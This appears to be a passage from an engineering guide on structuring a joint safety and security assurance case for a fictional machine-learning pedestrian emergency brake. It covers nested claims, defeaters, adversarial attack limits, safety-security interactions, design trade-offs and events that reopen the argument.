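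For the brake, that context could be a numbered configuration record with these entries:

- the exact file of each model, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
- the confidence thresholds and the rule for combining the detectors
- the camera, the image processing and any check that can discard a detection
- the computer and its software libraries

Testers put the record's number on every report. Results with a different number don't count unless the case explains why the difference is harmless.

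If both detectors run in the car, the maker may still cite A's ordinary miss rate and B's miss rate under attack in the same case. Unlike the faulty argument, this case connects the two test results to the complete braking system, because the pair misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do.

### The nested claims

No single published method covers the whole argument. AMLAS covers the learned component from requirements and training data to installation, but not deliberate attacks. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote at the consultancy Adelard are better for recording doubts, but they don't cover how to define the threat model. SSAF, the framework for coordinating separate safety and security teams, adds an argument about how the two fields affect each other. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), builds on SSAF and offers a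 framework for joint cases, because the club found little existing guidance on how to structure them.

Combining these ideas gives the following claims for the brake. The two limits on false braking are new and, like the others, fictional.

- The brake's overall risk is acceptable on its approved roads.
  - Its errors in ordinary use stay within the limits.
    - It misses at most 2% of pedestrians in each group and condition that the hazard analysis lists.
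    - It brakes needlessly in at most 0.3% of scenes without a pedestrian.
  - Its errors under the stated threat model stay within the limits.
    - An attacker can hide at most 50% of pedestrians.
    - An attacker can trigger false braking in at most 5% of scenes without a pedestrian.
  - Safety and security measures do not create unacceptable risks for each other.
  - No practicable alternative would do less harm.

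Bloomfield and colleagues justify each step in such a structure with a side claim that explains why the lower claims are enough to support the one above. For the top step, the side claim is that the list covers every serious way the brake can do harm. Suppose drivers switch the brake off because it keeps stopping the car for shadows. If the hazard analysis overlooked this, the top claim could be false even though all the lower claims were true.

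The argument includes the last claim because meeting the limits may not be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that acceptable safety in the UK typically means a risk is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". A brake that meets every limit can still fail this test if a cheap change would make it safer.

### Evidence and defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a new attack that hides 55% of pedestrians from the brake. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. For example, if the testers attacked an old version of B, the brake might still meet its limit, but the tests would not be good evidence that it does. The maker has to change the brake or restrict its use in the first case, but may only need to repeat the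 tests in the second.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misses | tests of A by group and condition, and tests of the complete brake | adding B doesn't delay A or cause another check to discard A's detections | the brake misses 4% of wheelchair users |
| Ordinary false braking | tests of the pair on scenes without pedestrians | the test scenes resemble the approved roads | the brake often reacts to a common type of bus shelter |
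| Hidden pedestrians | attacks on B and on the pair by testers who know both models | the attacks come close to the worst allowed change | a new attack hides 55% of pedestrians |
| Triggered false braking | none yet | not applicable yet | an attack on A alone works in more than 5% of empty scenes |
| Interactions | a log of how safety and security affect each other, with test results | the log includes every serious interaction | a failed security check switches off the camera |
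| No better alternative | measured errors and costs of the rejected options | the limits and estimates of harm are sound | an affordable radar would prevent more harm |

In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They must then show that a detector that meets it also meets the three original requirements. The brake's case should state its miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, because a combined score can stay the same when one rate worsens and the other improves.

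The claim about hidden pedestrians has the thinnest margin. If testers hide 480 of 1,000 pedestrians from B, the measured rate is 48%, but the true rate could still be above 50%. They would need about 1,700 pedestrians to be 95% confident that these attacks succeed at most half the time. Even then, a stronger attack could hide more. Raising B's threshold to reduce false alarms used up most of B's earlier ten-point margin.

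The case must also show that the evidence is trustworthy, which Bloomfield and colleagues treat as a separate claim. Failed attacks may mean that the detector is robust or that the attack software has a fault. Testers can check for a fault by running the same software against A, which it should fool about 90% of the time.

Bloomfield and colleagues looked for defeaters in two workshops with outside experts, and they suggest writing a counter case that tries to refute a claim. For the brake's security claims, the maker could pay an independent team to try to break the system, because the people who built the brake are likely to try the attacks they already had in mind when they designed it. The maker could then publish the rules of the test in the case.

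### The gap in the either-model design

Running A and B together limits hidden pedestrians but not deliberate false alarms. Let $G$ be the share of empty scenes in which an attacker can make the car brake. Fooling either detector is enough, so

$$G_{\text{pair}}\ge\max(G_A,G_B).$$

B's robustness therefore provides no protection if A is vulnerable.

If testers can make detector A report a pedestrian in 70% of empty scenes, the pair fails the 5% limit however well detector B performs. Testing A alone can therefore disprove the claim, but proving it would require strong attacks on both detectors. For example, if the true rates were 2% for A and 1% for B, the pair's rate would be at most 3%, because every successful attack has to fool at least one of them.

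The 0.25% maximum for ordinary false alarms is no substitute for these tests, because it covers scenes that nobody chose to fool the brake. The maker should mark this claim with the Goal Structuring Notation symbol for a claim that still lacks support. Until this claim is supported, the top claim is also unsupported, even if the evidence about ordinary errors and hidden pedestrians is good.

Signing camera images would narrow the gap, because the claim would then need to cover only what someone can put in front of the camera. But someone could put a life-size photograph of a person at the roadside, and even a perfectly accurate image classifier might label it a pedestrian. The braking system would need another source of information, such as depth, to distinguish the photograph from a real person.

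### How safety and security affect each other

Nikita Johnson developed SSAF's argument about these effects in her doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020). An interaction risk arises when something in safety or security changes a risk in the other field. In one of her examples, a firewall blocks a message needed for safety, such as a stop command. The argument's top claim is that interaction risks are acceptably managed. This is supported by a claim for each known risk, then the requirements for managing that risk, and finally a model of the interaction as evidence. The separate safety and security arguments provide the context.

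Johnson illustrates the links with an insulin pump. Its safety argument includes a claim that the pump is adequately protected against commands to deliver too much insulin. The evidence is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to an overdose. One event is a malicious command, which she links to a second diagram showing how an attacker could send one and which defences would stop it.

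In 2016, researchers disclosed three vulnerabilities in a real pump. It sent messages without encryption, had a weak connection procedure and did not reject old messages that an attacker sent again. Johnson added such weaknesses to the attack diagram and followed the link to the safety claim they undermined. The links show which part of the argument is damaged, but not how to repair it, and experts have to know about a connection before they can link it. Johnson built the example largely from published analyses, so it is better evidence that the method can represent such a problem than that a company would keep the links up to date.

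For the brake, the log should include these interactions:

| Measure or event | Effect on the other field | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team raises B's threshold | attackers can hide more pedestrians | new attack tests at that threshold |
| The security team adds signed images | checking a signature delays braking | timing on the car's computer |
| A signature is invalid | the brake may lose its camera image | tests of the response to invalid images |
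| The safety team adds a check for unusual objects | an attacker may trigger it to make the car ignore a pedestrian | attacks on the complete brake |

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar attack on a safety monitor, in which an attacker can push the detector's confidence outside the allowed range so that the system enters a restricted mode. They call this a possible denial-of-service attack, meaning one that makes a system unavailable. For an emergency brake, being unavailable is also a safety problem if a pedestrian steps into the road. Johnson (2021) makes this connection in *Rise of the Robots* with another medical example, an autonomous infusion pump, by linking attacks to the hazard of a forced handover to the operator.

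No one can be certain that the log is complete, and Johnson explicitly treats "sufficiently complete" as an assumption. The maker can make this assumption more believable by having each team review every safeguard the other adds. According to the UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), unmanaged tensions between security, safety and human factors can introduce more failure modes.

### Justifying the chosen operating point

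AMLAS provides a useful order for choosing a model. Developers first keep the candidates that satisfy the safety requirements, then compare their misses and false detections and choose one on the Pareto front. They record the reason in a development log. The brake's comparison also has to include designs that no training run would produce, such as adding a radar:

| Option | Missed in ordinary use | Missed under attack | Ordinary false alarms | Decision |
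|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | reject: too many attacked misses |
| B alone | 3% | 40% | 0.4% | reject: too many ordinary misses and false alarms |
| Brake if both report | 3% to 4% | 90% to 100% | at most 0.1% | reject: too many misses of both kinds |
| Brake if either reports, original threshold | at most 1% | at most 40% | 0.4% to 0.5% | reject: too many false alarms |
| Brake if either reports, raised threshold | at most 1% | at most 48% | 0.15% to 0.25% | provisional choice |
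| Brake if A or the radar reports | at most 1% | at most 30% | not measured | still open |

The provisional choice meets the three limits in the table, but the maker cannot yet claim that no better alternative exists. With the radar, the braking system would miss fewer pedestrians under attack, provided the threat model can exclude attacks on the radar itself. Cost may be a legitimate reason to reject the radar, but the case should then include the price and the expected benefit so that a reviewer can judge whether they are out of proportion.

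The maker also needs a reason, besides the 50% limit, to prefer the pair to A alone. In 10,000 ordinary encounters with pedestrians, A misses about 100. If the car passes 100 empty scenes for every pedestrian, the pair raises at most 1,500 more false alarms than A over the same distance. If each false alarm does a hundredth of the harm of a miss, these do at most as much harm as 15 misses. So even without attacks, the pair is at least as good as A alone if B finds at least 15 of the 100 pedestrians that A misses. If B finds fewer, the case should state whether the choice depends on the break-even attack rate or on the 50% limit.

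Existing guidance gives limited help with such decisions. In her 2021 slides, Johnson still listed advice on trade-offs as an open question for SSAF. According to the SCSC's 2025 web page *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the club had published its guidance on coordinating safety and security but was still considering how to trade off their risks. George Despotou and Tim Kelly proposed writing trade-offs as explicit arguments. This suits the brake because, unlike a log that contains only the chosen design, it lets a reviewer compare the options and challenge the reason for rejecting each one.

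### One combined case or two linked cases

A single case makes it easier to keep all the evidence tied to one configuration. It also forces the teams to face a conflict before someone signs the top claim. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's code of practice on safety and cybersecurity, which the club's guidance extends, is consistent with this approach. According to Vankeirsbilck's summary in *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, one of the code's principles requires the risk justification to cover both safety and security, and another requires the two assessments to inform each other and lead to a coherent solution.

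Two linked cases are easier for specialists to maintain. The security team can respond to a newly published attack without rewriting the hazard analysis, and it can keep details that would help an attacker in a restricted document. A company may also have different assessors for safety and security. But if the safety team updates its case for a new model and the security team doesn't, each document may look complete even though they describe different versions of the braking system.

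The security team may not have a written security case to link to. Johnson notes that security engineers rarely use assurance cases and that their argument may exist only in their heads. Someone would then have to write it down before the safety team could check what it depends on.

A sensible compromise for the brake is a short shared case above two detailed ones. The shared part would contain the configuration record, the top claim, the interactions and the reasons for the chosen design. The safety team would maintain the evidence on ordinary errors, and the security team would maintain the evidence on attacks. One named person should be responsible for the shared part, because otherwise each team could assume the other had checked the links.

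Johnson's version of the joint argument gives safety and security equal weight, but she also describes one whose top claim covers only what one field contributes to risk in the other. That would suit the brake, since hidden pedestrians and false braking can both injure people. The shared case could be the safety case, with attacks included among the causes of each hazard. Theft of customers' data would need a separate security case.

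### Events that reopen the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues divide their top claim into two parts: the system meets its requirements when it enters service, and it will continue to meet them. For the second part, the brake's maker has to decide in advance which events will reopen the argument:

| Event | Claims to reopen | What may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining A | all of them | the hazard analysis, the limits and the test images |
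| Retraining only B | false braking, attacks, interactions and the choice of design | A's test results on ordinary misses, if A still runs without delay |
| A stronger attack | attacks, interactions and the choice of design | results for ordinary use, if the brake stays the same |
| A new estimate of how often attacks occur | the choice of design, and any limit based on the old estimate | all measured error rates |
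| A new place of use | all of them | results that don't depend on the surroundings, such as computing time |

Any retraining, even a small update, should trigger a check of the configuration record, because the model can fail on different pedestrians while its average accuracy stays the same. Changes to a threshold, a software library or the rule for combining detectors should trigger the same check. The British standards organisation's guide to changing a system that combines functional safety and cybersecurity likewise includes an assessment of the previous assurance case (BSI, 2025).

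If a stronger attack is found, the argument may need to be reopened long before the maker can repair the brake. Johnson gives the example of Aurora, a 2007 test that showed a cyber attack could destroy physical equipment. Six years later, only two suppliers of protective relays offered a device that protected against it. The brake's case should therefore include a temporary response, such as warning drivers or restricting use on some roads, and a deadline for reviewing it.

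A change in the estimated attack rate is harder to notice than a new model or a published attack. Johnson (2021) lists when to bring the two teams back together as an open question, so the maker has to choose the attack rate that triggers a joint review. That rate should be well below the break-even rate, to leave time for a new design. The teams should also review the design if the estimate falls, because the maker may be accepting extra false alarms for protection that hardly anyone needs.

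Monitoring may reveal problems that none of these events would. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks a system's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements still make sense. In one project, a system for diagnosing prostate cancer could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the image. The developers had not foreseen this hazard and had to reconsider their hazard analysis. The brake's maker could similarly discover that drivers have started to rely on the brake and pay less attention to the road.

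Using the system in a new place changes both halves of the argument. If the maker extends the brake's approval from country roads to city centres, the car will meet more pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and more advertisements with life-size pictures of people. Attackers will also have more places to put up a printed pattern. The maker has to repeat the tests for ordinary errors with city images and revise the threat model before running new attacks. Until those results are available, the approval should cover only country roads.
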